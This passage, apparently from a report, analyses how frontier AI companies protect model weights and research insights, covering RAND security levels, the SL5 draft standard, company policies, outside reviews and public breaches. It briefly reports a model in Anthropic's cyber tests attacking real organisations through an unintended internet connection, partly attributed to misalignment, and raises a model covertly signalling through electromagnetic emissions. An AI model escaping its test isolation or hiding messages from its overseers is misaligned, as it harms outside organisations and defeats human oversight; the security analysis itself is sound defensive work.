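The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what was needed. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people or fewer, and others thought this unnecessary or impossible. The experts agreed more on which measures to include than on which matter most, so a company that can afford only half the list gets little guidance about which half to choose.

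### How a limit on outgoing data works

The limit on output at SL4 is one of the few measures whose effect anyone can calculate. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at ten megabits per second. Compression shortens these times.

Limiting outgoing data to ten megabits per second gives the company nine days to notice the theft of the model instead of two hours, but it helps only if somebody notices in that time. According to RAND, most advanced state-sponsored groups stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. To make the transfer last a year, the company would have to lower the limit to about 0.25 megabits per second. It would also have to apply the limit to all exits combined, because ten exits limited to ten megabits per second each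 would let the whole model out in about 22 hours.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold a model's weights. Some thought the limit extremely useful and almost free, while others thought it both ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they imagined different uses. At five bytes per token, a limit of ten megabits per second allows 250,000 tokens per second, enough for 5,000 people who each receive 50 tokens per second. That is plenty for an internal research model but probably not for a public service with millions of users. The company could serve more users by running many groups of servers, each with its own limit, but an intruder who controlled several groups could take a different part of the weights from each.

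Training across several sites is even harder, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues propose confining each set of systems with direct access to protected weights to a single building. Any data too large for the limit would have to move between buildings on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

### The draft standard for SL5

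Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and changes to chips. Security engineers from frontier AI companies helped to write it, which makes the requirements more likely to be workable but also gave the companies some influence over rules they may one day have to follow.

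The draft covers more than RAND's study of weights. It deals with tampering and disruption as well as theft, and is meant to protect research, the data that goes into models and their output. It mainly concerns a company that is close to automating its own AI research, for which an internal model may be worth more than a public one.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the American standards agency. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds guidance and specific values. For example, the catalogue requires an organisation to restrict who may enter a facility unescorted but lets it choose the necessary clearance, and the overlay specifies that clearance. Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for this format. High-security organisations already use the catalogue, they will find the additions easier to adopt, and everyone can see exactly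 what SL5 adds. The drawback is that the overlay cannot be used alone. Most of the controls that SL5 needs are in existing government baselines, and the team has yet to map these to SL5 in detail.

The draft covers ten of the catalogue's families of controls:

- access control
- configuration management
- identification and authentication
- physical and environmental protection
- programme management
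- personnel security
- system and services acquisition
- supply chain risk management
- system and communications protection
- system and information integrity

Incident response is not among them, probably because a company can prepare for it more quickly than it can put up a building.

All protected work takes place on a network with no outside connection. The systems with direct access to protected weights are kept in smaller areas of this network called "weight enclaves". Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations in an enclave, and at least one of them must hold the highest of five staff clearances. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither can act alone. Thiergart and colleagues consider the rule particularly important because a private company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Under this rule,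 bribing one employee is not enough, although two employees could still conspire.

Another control allows only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed to run in an enclave. Nobody may write and run code there interactively, as many researchers normally do. So that research can continue, the draft allows untested code elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few privileges. Experiments that an AI model has designed would also run in these environments.

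Staff vetting starts with a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American government clearances. The company also interviews people in the two most sensitive groups and their referees. It repeats the screening every 13 months for the most sensitive jobs and every 18 months for the least. Only people with the highest clearance may enter protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, and suggests that companies may need government help.

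The draft also requires shielded racks for the computers in an enclave, because a nearby attacker might recover information from their electromagnetic emissions. The shielding has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of ten billion. The draft includes the possibility that an advanced model could deliberately vary these emissions to send a message out. It gives no evidence that any model has done so, but the shielding is already needed to stop spies.

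### Extending the levels to algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five classes of attacker and add a second set of defences. They call the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and those for insights ISL1 to ISL5. They list 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. Most of the six depend on somebody seeing, hearing or remembering something. They include surveillance from outside or inside a building, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and learning them from former employees.

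Model weights are easier to centralise than research insights because hardly anyone needs to read them. A company can keep them on a few servers and let staff send questions through an interface. Researchers have to understand an insight before they can apply it, so it spreads to everyone who works with it, often including the engineers who run the finished model. Limiting the rate of outgoing data doesn't protect insights, because a page of notes can be sent in a few thousandths of a second at ten megabits per second.

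The company also can't concentrate on a few large secrets, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The defences they propose therefore restrict people more than files. They think a normal company could manage ISL3, which requires formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. They expect ISL4 and ISL5 to change how an organisation works and to hinder research more than the equivalent security levels for weights would.

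The experts judged each attack vector either feasible or infeasible for a given attacker, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a feasibility score from 1 to 5. A score of 5 may therefore mean that nearly all the experts thought the attack possible, without meaning that it would usually succeed.

A company may choose different security levels for its two main assets, such as WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. This choice is consistent, though a state that cannot steal the model may still steal the methods and train its own. Choosing ISL4 and WSL2 makes less sense, because stolen weights reveal some of the methods that produced them. An attacker could learn some of the secrets the company was trying hardest to protect by stealing the weights, which are easier to steal.

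### Strong networks and weakly vetted staff

A company that has SL4 controls on its network but screens and monitors its staff only to the SL2 standard is at SL2 by RAND's definitions, rather than SL4 or a compromise of SL3. SL3 requires a system that stops insiders, and this company's system probably does not. The definition of SL2 does not cover insiders at all, although RAND regards them as one of the biggest risks at that level.

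That verdict is a little harsh. A hardware limit on output slows down an employee as much as an outsider, and a foreign criminal gang with no contacts inside the company would still face SL4 defences. Only someone who works there, or can recruit someone who does, could easily exploit the gap. An employee might, for example, carry the weights out on a disk if nobody checks what staff bring in and take home. A single number doesn't show this, so it would be more informative for the company to say that it can probably stop OC4 attacks over the network but has no reliable defence against insiders. A state is likely to notice the difference, since it has people trained to recruit insiders as well as to break into networks.

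### Whether any system can stop a state

Some of the experts whom RAND interviewed claimed that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation. If they are right, SL5 describes something that cannot exist. The argument from this to the conclusion that high security is pointless has two premises:

1. A leading state that tries hard enough can get into any system that people use.
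2. If an attacker can get into a system, its defences are worthless against him.

Past breaches give the first premise some support. RAND names American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. These cases cannot show how often states fail, because states have no reason to announce failed operations. Other experts in the same study thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and public evidence does not settle the disagreement.

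The second premise is wrong, because defences can be useful without being perfect. Even the most capable states can run only a handful of OC5 operations, so a company that can stop most OC4 operations forces a state to use one of its OC5 operations or give up. Most companies are not worth an OC5 operation, but a frontier AI company might be, especially if it has a model that can speed up AI research. The objection is therefore more serious for these companies than for almost any others.

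Delay also has some value against an attacker who will eventually succeed. If he takes three years to reach a particular model, freely available models may have overtaken it by then. Delay helps less if he can stay in the system, because he can then take the next model as soon as the company finishes training it.

### Attackers with AI tools

RAND classifies an operation by comparing it with what a given number of people could do with a given amount of skill, time and money. AI tools increase what the same people can do, so an amateur with a capable model may be able to match an OC2 professional. A system at SL1 would keep that rating but stop fewer of its actual attackers. RAND expected something like this, and warned that its scores described current feasibility and might change substantially.

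In 2026 tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, each attempt on a simulated company network with the open model GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so the whole OC1 budget of $1,000 would pay for 21 attempts. Much of the expertise that used to separate OC1 from OC2 is now available for tens of dollars. Amateurs still do not match criminal syndicates, because they would have to find a way into a real network and get past its defenders. But open models are now only months behind closed ones, so a company that reviews its defences once a year may face tools that nobody outside a few laboratories had at the last review.

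AI probably affects software updates more directly than any other security measure. RAND recommends "moderately frequent" updates at SL1, "frequent" ones at SL2 and "very frequent" ones at SL3. The frequency needed depends on how quickly attackers can turn a published fix into a working attack. In the Firefox test that Epoch AI reported, GLM-5.3 did this for about $1,000 per release, a tenth of an OC2 budget. An update schedule that was good enough for SL2 in 2024 may no longer be good enough now.

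Other measures should hold up better against attackers who use AI. An AI tool may help an intruder stay hidden, but it does not shorten a nine-day transfer. Rules that require two people in a room are also hard to defeat with programming skill alone. Defenders can use AI to find their own flaws, so its overall effect on a company's security depends partly on whether the company finds them before its attackers do.

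Cryptography is a special case because many other measures rely on it. Encryption protects stored weights and the links between buildings, and digital signatures determine which programs may run in an enclave. If an AI model found a practical way to break a common method, several supposedly independent layers could fail together. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between buildings. This guards against a flaw in one device but would not help if both used the broken method.

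On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" in these discoveries. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that, on the same day, the NSA separately described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat".

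Two days earlier, Anthropic had published an AI model's theoretical results against lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but reduced its long-term confidence in some of these methods. Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies were referring to this work. In its guidance, the NSA neither withdrew the lattice-based standards nor claimed that anyone had broken the older methods it told operators to replace. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, so on this evidence AI companies' defences had not suddenly weakened.

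The NSA's more urgent warning concerns a longer period. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues that the two statements address different questions. Spies already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, so information that must stay secret for decades may already be at risk. That could include customers' conversations and some research plans, but mostly not model weights, because a model intercepted in 2026 will probably be obsolete by the time anyone can decrypt it.

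## What companies and outside assessors say about current security

A company's security posture is the set of defences it has in operation, not those it has promised or planned. Outsiders can't observe a frontier AI company's posture directly, so they must infer it from evidence that varies widely in quality.

A company's policy that promises to limit how fast data can leave the servers holding a model's weights shows only what the company intends. A statement that the limit is already in operation is better evidence, though the company chooses what to disclose and may not know that data can leave by a route the limit doesn't cover. An outsider's estimate is free of the company's interest in looking good, but it adds judgement and no new facts if the outsider has read only the company's own statements. The best evidence comes from a reviewer who can inspect the settings and test the limit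 by trying to send a terabyte out.

This ranking has exceptions. A precise description of a control can be more informative than a review that ends in a single number, and a review done before a major change to the network may be out of date. Companies' promises also now carry some legal weight. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and barred them from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Companies that signed the European Union's 2025 code of practice must also specify which attackers they aim to stop, although they report this to the EU's AI Office, not the public.

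### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, links the company's precautions to what its models can do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 restricts what customers can do with the model and protects its weights from theft.

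Anthropic aimed to stop activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most of its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with a new chain of attacks or by recruiting an employee.

Anthropic justified these exclusions by saying it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm, presumably because a state that can mount such an operation already has weapons scientists. This argument is reasonable for weapons, but it does not cover a state that wants the model to help its own AI developers, or one that steals the weights and then loses them to somebody less capable.

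A few days before applying ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded what it called sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. These are people who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process model weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that this might describe many of the company's employees. For example, the standard did not require Anthropic to be able to stop an engineer who maintains a training cluster from stealing the weights, although she is among the people best able to do so.

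ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but a company could fully satisfy ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, because a company at SL3 can probably stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates. Anthropic may well do more than its own standard requires. The controls it listed in 2025 include requiring two people to approve access to the weights, which hinders a dishonest engineer whether or not the standard covers insiders.

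In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing if its safeguards were not good enough for its models. The new version dropped that commitment when Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, partly because Anthropic thought one company could not reach the highest levels of security without help. The rewrite introduced roadmaps with goals for future safeguards, and Risk Reports, which describe the risks from Anthropic's models and the measures in place against them.

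The change weakened Anthropic's promises, so outsiders can infer less from the policy about what the company will do if its security falls behind its models. But regular reports on existing measures are better evidence of its security than promises, if the reports are specific.

The Risk Report of February 2026 describes two controls specific enough to assess. One is binary allowlisting, under which a computer runs only programs on an approved list. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the program inside it should fail to start. The control is much less effective against an intruder who uses software already on the list, and someone with a stolen login may not need to install anything else. Researchers, for example, need tools that run whatever code they type, and an intruder who takes over a researcher's session can use the same tools.

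The other control is a limit on outbound bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave. Its value depends almost entirely on how low the limit is, and Anthropic did not give a figure when it announced its limits in 2025. It has some reason to keep the figure secret, since attackers could use it to stay just below the rate that triggers an alarm. But without the figure, outsiders can't tell whether the limit gives the security team a few hours or two weeks to respond.

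Anthropic's tests of its models' hacking ability showed that a company can believe a security control is working when it is missing. Anthropic ran 141,006 such tests that were supposed to have no internet access, but in a handful of them an error left the connection open and the model attacked real organisations. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that this happened as early as April 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in late July, when it checked its records after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told them that many security specialists would consider this "sloppy".

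These failures involved the isolation of test environments, and the model weights may be better protected. They still bear indirectly on the security of the weights, because a limit on outgoing data is useful only if somebody notices the traffic. In this case, unexpected traffic went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic has since changed its rules. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company strengthened its security, adjusted its training, and attributed the incidents partly to the model's misaligned behaviour.

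### OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, which sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, while one with Critical capability could open up new routes. A High model needs security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard, which calls for layered defences, strict access control, secure software development, continuous monitoring and regular third-party audits. OpenAI first applied its High precautions in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, because of the model's biological capabilities.

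The High standard is mostly a list of good practices and is not tied to one of RAND's levels. Two companies could both claim layered defences and tight access control even if only one could stop a criminal syndicate. It is easier to hold Anthropic to its standard, because it specifies which attackers the company should be able to stop.

OpenAI had not yet written its standard for Critical models when it published the revised framework. It promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The promise is strong in one respect, because it applies during development and so protects models that no customer has used. But OpenAI itself writes the standard that ends the halt, and it could set a weak one. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

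OpenAI said more about its actual systems in a June 2024 article on its research infrastructure. It wrote that several people had to approve access to storage containing sensitive weights, and that its research environment could connect only to a fixed list of internet addresses. Such a list stops an intruder from sending files straight to his own server, but he may be able to send them through an approved service, and the list doesn't limit how fast he can do so. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported further measures at OpenAI, including fingerprint scanners on some rooms and the isolation of some technology on computers with no network connection.

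More recently, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people from American intelligence agencies to help them resist foreign espionage. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence on such threats and so has a commercial interest in the subject, says that states target large technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. The hires suggest that both companies now take state attackers seriously, but they are weaker evidence that either company could stop one, because a former intelligence officer who knows how states recruit insiders still needs the authority to restrict what researchers can see.

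### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. The February 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks. The higher levels depend more on a model's value to a rival developer than on its value to a terrorist: SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate a research team's work.

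SL2 is a low level for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because it gives no assurance against a criminal syndicate or an insider. Anthropic's standard for a similar danger was stricter on outside attackers. DeepMind presents its levels as recommendations for the whole field, and says its own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

These levels are recommendations, not evidence of how secure Google actually is. Its protection of model weights may be considerably better than the framework recommends, because Google runs its own data centres, designs many of its own chips and has defended large online services against foreign states for well over a decade. It may also be worse in places, because a very large company has more staff and more systems through which an intruder can enter.

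Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it was still giving away the weights of its main models. Meta says it will not release a model that would significantly increase the risk of a catastrophe, and will limit access to a core research team and protect the model against hacking and theft. If a model could uniquely enable a catastrophe, Meta says it will stop development, let only a small number of experts use the model, and protect it against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. That qualification matters because the measures that would stop a state are expensive and slow down research. The framework doesn't specify which attackers the protection should stop.

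In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI claims that its security is good enough to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. This claim is stronger than Meta's because it describes current security. Taken literally, it would put xAI close to SL3, at least against criminals, since the criminal syndicates RAND describes are motivated non-state attackers. The claim also covers more than weights, including information that people can leak in conversation. The framework contains little evidence for such a broad claim, which by implication does not extend to attacks by states.

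### Chinese developers

Leading Chinese developers have published far less about how they protect their models, partly because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI release the weights of many of their best models. These companies still have other secrets to protect.

Chinese AI companies have published mostly joint promises about their security. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include investing in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance that cover the security of data and of the underlying software and hardware. Neither document specifies what kind of attacker the companies must be able to stop.

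The states that pose a threat also depend on where a company is based. A Chinese company's most likely foreign intruders include American intelligence services, and its own government may be able to get what it wants by asking. RAND's levels assume that the company is trying to keep the attacker out, so they are of little use for assessing a state whose requests the company can't refuse. American companies have a similar problem, though they have more room to object in court.

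### What outsiders estimate

Several organisations score the companies' published frameworks. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated how well the companies manage risk, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. In the same month the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI each received a D, and DeepSeek and Zhipu AI each received an F.

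These scores cover much more than security and depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish, so a company could improve its score by writing a better document without changing its systems. Google's low rating from SaferAI may be a fair assessment of its framework, but it does not show that Google's network is less secure than OpenAI's. The scores are most useful for comparing companies' promises, which matter because a company that has never defined which attackers it aims to stop can hardly check whether it would stop them.

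Estimates of the companies' actual security level are rarer. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from the spring of 2026, describes the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It concludes that they are not protected against nation-states and argues that they should start by improving the security of their internal models.

A single rating for the whole industry hides differences between companies that a thief could exploit. A state that wants any frontier model can target the company with the weakest defences. If four companies were at SL3 and a fifth with an equally good model was at SL2, the average would be close to SL3, but the state would only have to defeat SL2 defences. The rating also implies that all the companies can stop insiders, although Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not require this.

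A former member of Anthropic's security team gives a less favourable assessment in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2022 that team had two members, both part-time. The speaker thinks the companies cannot yet protect themselves against states, but admires the people now working on the problem and admits to having less experience than some of the audience.

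The size of the team in 2022 helps explain why the companies started so far behind. Their models became valuable to foreign governments within a few years, while new buildings, vetted staff and specialised hardware take years to arrange. But the team's size in 2022 is weak evidence about security in late 2026, because Anthropic has grown enormously since then and a former employee's knowledge of a network goes out of date quickly. The title's "on track" claim is also a forecast. It could be right even if a company's present defences are good, because its next model may attract a stronger attacker.

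### Reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI gave outsiders much deeper access than any of these estimates relied on. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the behaviour and safety of AI models. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the staff responsible. OpenAI said the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls.

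The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its agreement with OpenAI, under which a team of six works inside the company for four months and publishes two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. The blogger welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

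These reviews will provide little evidence about whether a foreign state could steal OpenAI's weights, because they address a different danger. Apollo is examining whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. The monitoring could also help detect intruders, since a system that flags a model copying files at an odd hour might flag a person doing the same. But none of the four is assigned to break in from outside, test the limits on outgoing data or check how OpenAI vets its staff.

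On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on reviews that addressed security at Anthropic and OpenAI. The reviews placed both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). The newspaper described the companies' systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones, and said misuse could be catastrophic. A German article published the same day, Dobler's *Anthropic und OpenAI* (2026), also reports that neither company has adequate protection against state hackers.

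If reviewers with inside access reached this conclusion, it is the best public evidence about either company's security level, but the short published summaries don't show whether that happened. EconoTimes does not identify the reviewers, date their work, describe their access or mention a published report, and it includes no reply from either company. It credits RAND with writing the standards the reviewers applied but does not say RAND carried out the reviews.

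Each of these details would change how much the finding is worth:

- **The reviewers.** A firm that the company hired and could dismiss has a reason to be lenient, while one that hopes to sell it further services may have a reason to be alarming.
- **The date.** Both companies discovered serious failures in July 2026 and tightened their controls afterwards, so a review from June could already be out of date in December.
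- **The access.** A team that spent weeks trying to reach the weights would know far more than one that interviewed managers and compared their answers with RAND's list of measures.
- **The published findings.** A full report would show which measures were missing, and other specialists could check whether the rating followed from them.
- **The companies' replies.** A company that disputed the rating might have evidence that the reviewers lacked, and one that accepted it would settle much of the doubt.

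The phrase "at or just below level three" is also ambiguous, because RAND's scale has no level between two and three. "Just below" might mean that the company lacks a few minor measures or that an employee could easily steal the weights, and these call for very different responses.

Anthropic's own exclusions would be enough to produce such a rating, because a company that defended itself well against criminals but met only the ASL-3 standard on insiders would be just below SL3. This is a guess about the reviewers' reasoning, and it would not explain OpenAI's rating, since OpenAI has not published a comparable exclusion.

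The warning about states adds less to the rating than it seems to, because RAND does not expect a company at SL3 to stop even a standard operation by a leading state. Anyone who accepts the rating should already expect the companies to be vulnerable to one. This holds even though, as EconoTimes points out, the rating applies to the companies and the warning to their AI systems. "Highly vulnerable" adds information if it means that the reviewers found an actual route to the weights, but not if it only restates the definition of SL3.

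A company at SL3 has no assurance against a state, but the rating does not mean that a state's first attempt will succeed or that anyone has stolen a model.

The reported level is close to the one in *Closing the AI Security Gap* and consistent with what the companies had said about themselves. Anthropic never claimed that its ASL-3 standard would stop a state that targets the company, and no developer has publicly claimed to have reached SL4. This agreement makes a level of around SL3 more believable, although it would be stronger support if the essay and the reviews were known to rest on separate evidence. The report also raises the possibility that one or both companies are below SL3, which is more surprising because they would then lack reliable protection against criminals or their own staff.

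## Known intrusions and leaks, and what they show

Most evidence about the companies' security comes from the companies themselves or from reviews that nobody has published in full. Breaches are easier to check because someone else usually knows about them, such as the attacker, a journalist, a prosecutor or another victim. In the public cases, no outsider copied the complete weights of a frontier AI company's model. Intruders and insiders have reached other valuable things, though, and how each case came to light helps readers judge how many other cases remain hidden.

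### Break-ins from outside

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. BTW Media reports that the hacker took details from these discussions but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board, but not the public or federal law enforcement. The staff learned of the breach in April 2023, according to *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024). The breach became public 15 months later, after two people spoke anonymously to the New York Times.

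OpenAI kept quiet about the breach because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. That reason overlooks the know-how a rival would want from such a forum. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign power. This is hard to check, since OpenAI never asked the authorities to investigate. Even if OpenAI was right, one person acting alone had got into its staff's internal discussions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, had warned in a memo that foreign intelligence services such as China's might be able to reach the company's systems. OpenAI later dismissed him, and its spokesperson said the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo.

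In September 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI disclosed that they had broken into OpenAI's systems with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The Free Press Journal's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* describes how they combined a bug in OpenAI's image decoder, which let a specially made file overwrite part of the computer's memory, with a weakness in how users signed in. They started at OpenAI's community forum and reached the ChatGPT account of an employee, who had connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Codex had access to the company's internal code. The researchers made it submit a proposed code change to prove they had got in, and then told OpenAI.

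According to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, the researchers gained access to the code less than 72 hours after the first discovery. OpenAI thanked them, restricted what the forum's sign-in tokens could do and cancelled the affected ones. Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* reports that the researchers stole no source code and calls their work an authorised assessment. "Authorised" is slightly too generous, because the forum was outside the scope of OpenAI's programme for rewarding people who report flaws, although OpenAI still paid the researchers $6,500.

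The case is stronger evidence of a risk to algorithmic insights than to weights, because the researchers stopped at the code and never tried to reach a model's files. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites people familiar with OpenAI who said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. If that was still true in the summer of 2026, a thief who took over the same account might have learned a lot.

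The attack was also cheap. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* puts the cost of AI tokens at less than $3,000 for the researchers' whole two-month project, which also found flaws in Slack, Zoom and Meta's systems. RAND assumes that an OC2 attacker has a budget of $10,000. Comparing the two figures somewhat overstates what amateurs could do, because the $3,000 leaves out the pay of three experts, and Anthropic had given them a special version of Claude reserved for qualified security practitioners. Claude Opus 4.8 had failed over several sessions to produce a working attack, and the researchers succeeded only after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which let them exploit flaws that had presumably existed all along.

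### Contractors, suppliers and hosts

An intruder can bypass an AI company's defences by going through a firm the company trusts. In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Anthropic had restricted the model to defensive security work at around 40 invited organisations, according to Fortune (2026). While their access lasted, the users bypassed the vetting meant to keep the model away from attackers, but they did not steal the model.

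In November 2025 an attacker stole data about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed how people used OpenAI's site for developers. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* lists names, email addresses and approximate locations among the stolen data, but no passwords or payment details. Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 9 November, and Mondo's *Procurjeli podaci korisnika* reports that OpenAI received the confirmed details 16 days later, on 25 November. OpenAI then quickly warned its customers and dropped the supplier.

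The closest thing to a publicly known theft of weights happened at Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks holds other firms' models, though it is not a frontier AI company itself. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026. Investigators attributed it to a well-known criminal group. On 24 October, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider that hosted those machines.

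In its first public notice, on 9 October, Fireworks said it had found no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models. On 9 November it disclosed that intruders had accessed login secrets, fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). A second break-in might explain the change, but UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* connects the loss of the models with the first, in which case the October notice was wrong. A company that has just discovered an intruder often can't yet know what the intruder reached, so "no evidence of access" means little in the first few days.

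The accounts also leave it unclear what the intruders got. 杨 and UNN both describe models still in development. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, calls the weights incomplete, which could also mean that some of the files were missing. A model taken late in its training may work quite well, while half the files of a finished model would be nearly useless. The accounts do not establish that the intruders copied the weights out rather than only opening them.

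The intruders probably did not want the weights. Fireworks connects the attacks with "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal credentials for AI services and resell the access. Greig reports that some victims of such schemes incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. A criminal can make money this way without moving a terabyte of files or finding a buyer for a stolen model.

### Accidental exposure

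In March 2026 Fortune journalists found unpublished Anthropic blog posts about Mythos in a data store that anyone could open. The files came from Anthropic's web content management system. That month Anthropic also exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

These mistakes did not expose any model's weights. The posts revealed a product that Anthropic had not yet announced. Claude Code's source shows how Anthropic gets good programming work out of a model, which is useful to a competitor, but it does not show how to train a model. Still, the posts became public because a journalist found them, and a foreign intelligence service that found the same store first would have had no reason to tell anyone. Intrusion detection tools also help little when the company itself has made the files public, because a hostile visitor who opens them looks like any other visitor.

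### Insiders and espionage

In March 2024 American prosecutors indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to OODA Loop's *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), a Chinese AI start-up had offered him a job as chief technology officer. Google, unlike the younger AI companies, had invested in counter-espionage for years. The case concerned know-how, which engineers can often read as part of their jobs.

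OpenAI found a suspected insider much faster in 2026. PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026) reports that someone plugged in a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September, and that staff found it two days later. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors made the case public on 13 October. Prosecutors allege that he had no permission to enter the room, and that security officers found a second recorder in a bag with his identity card.

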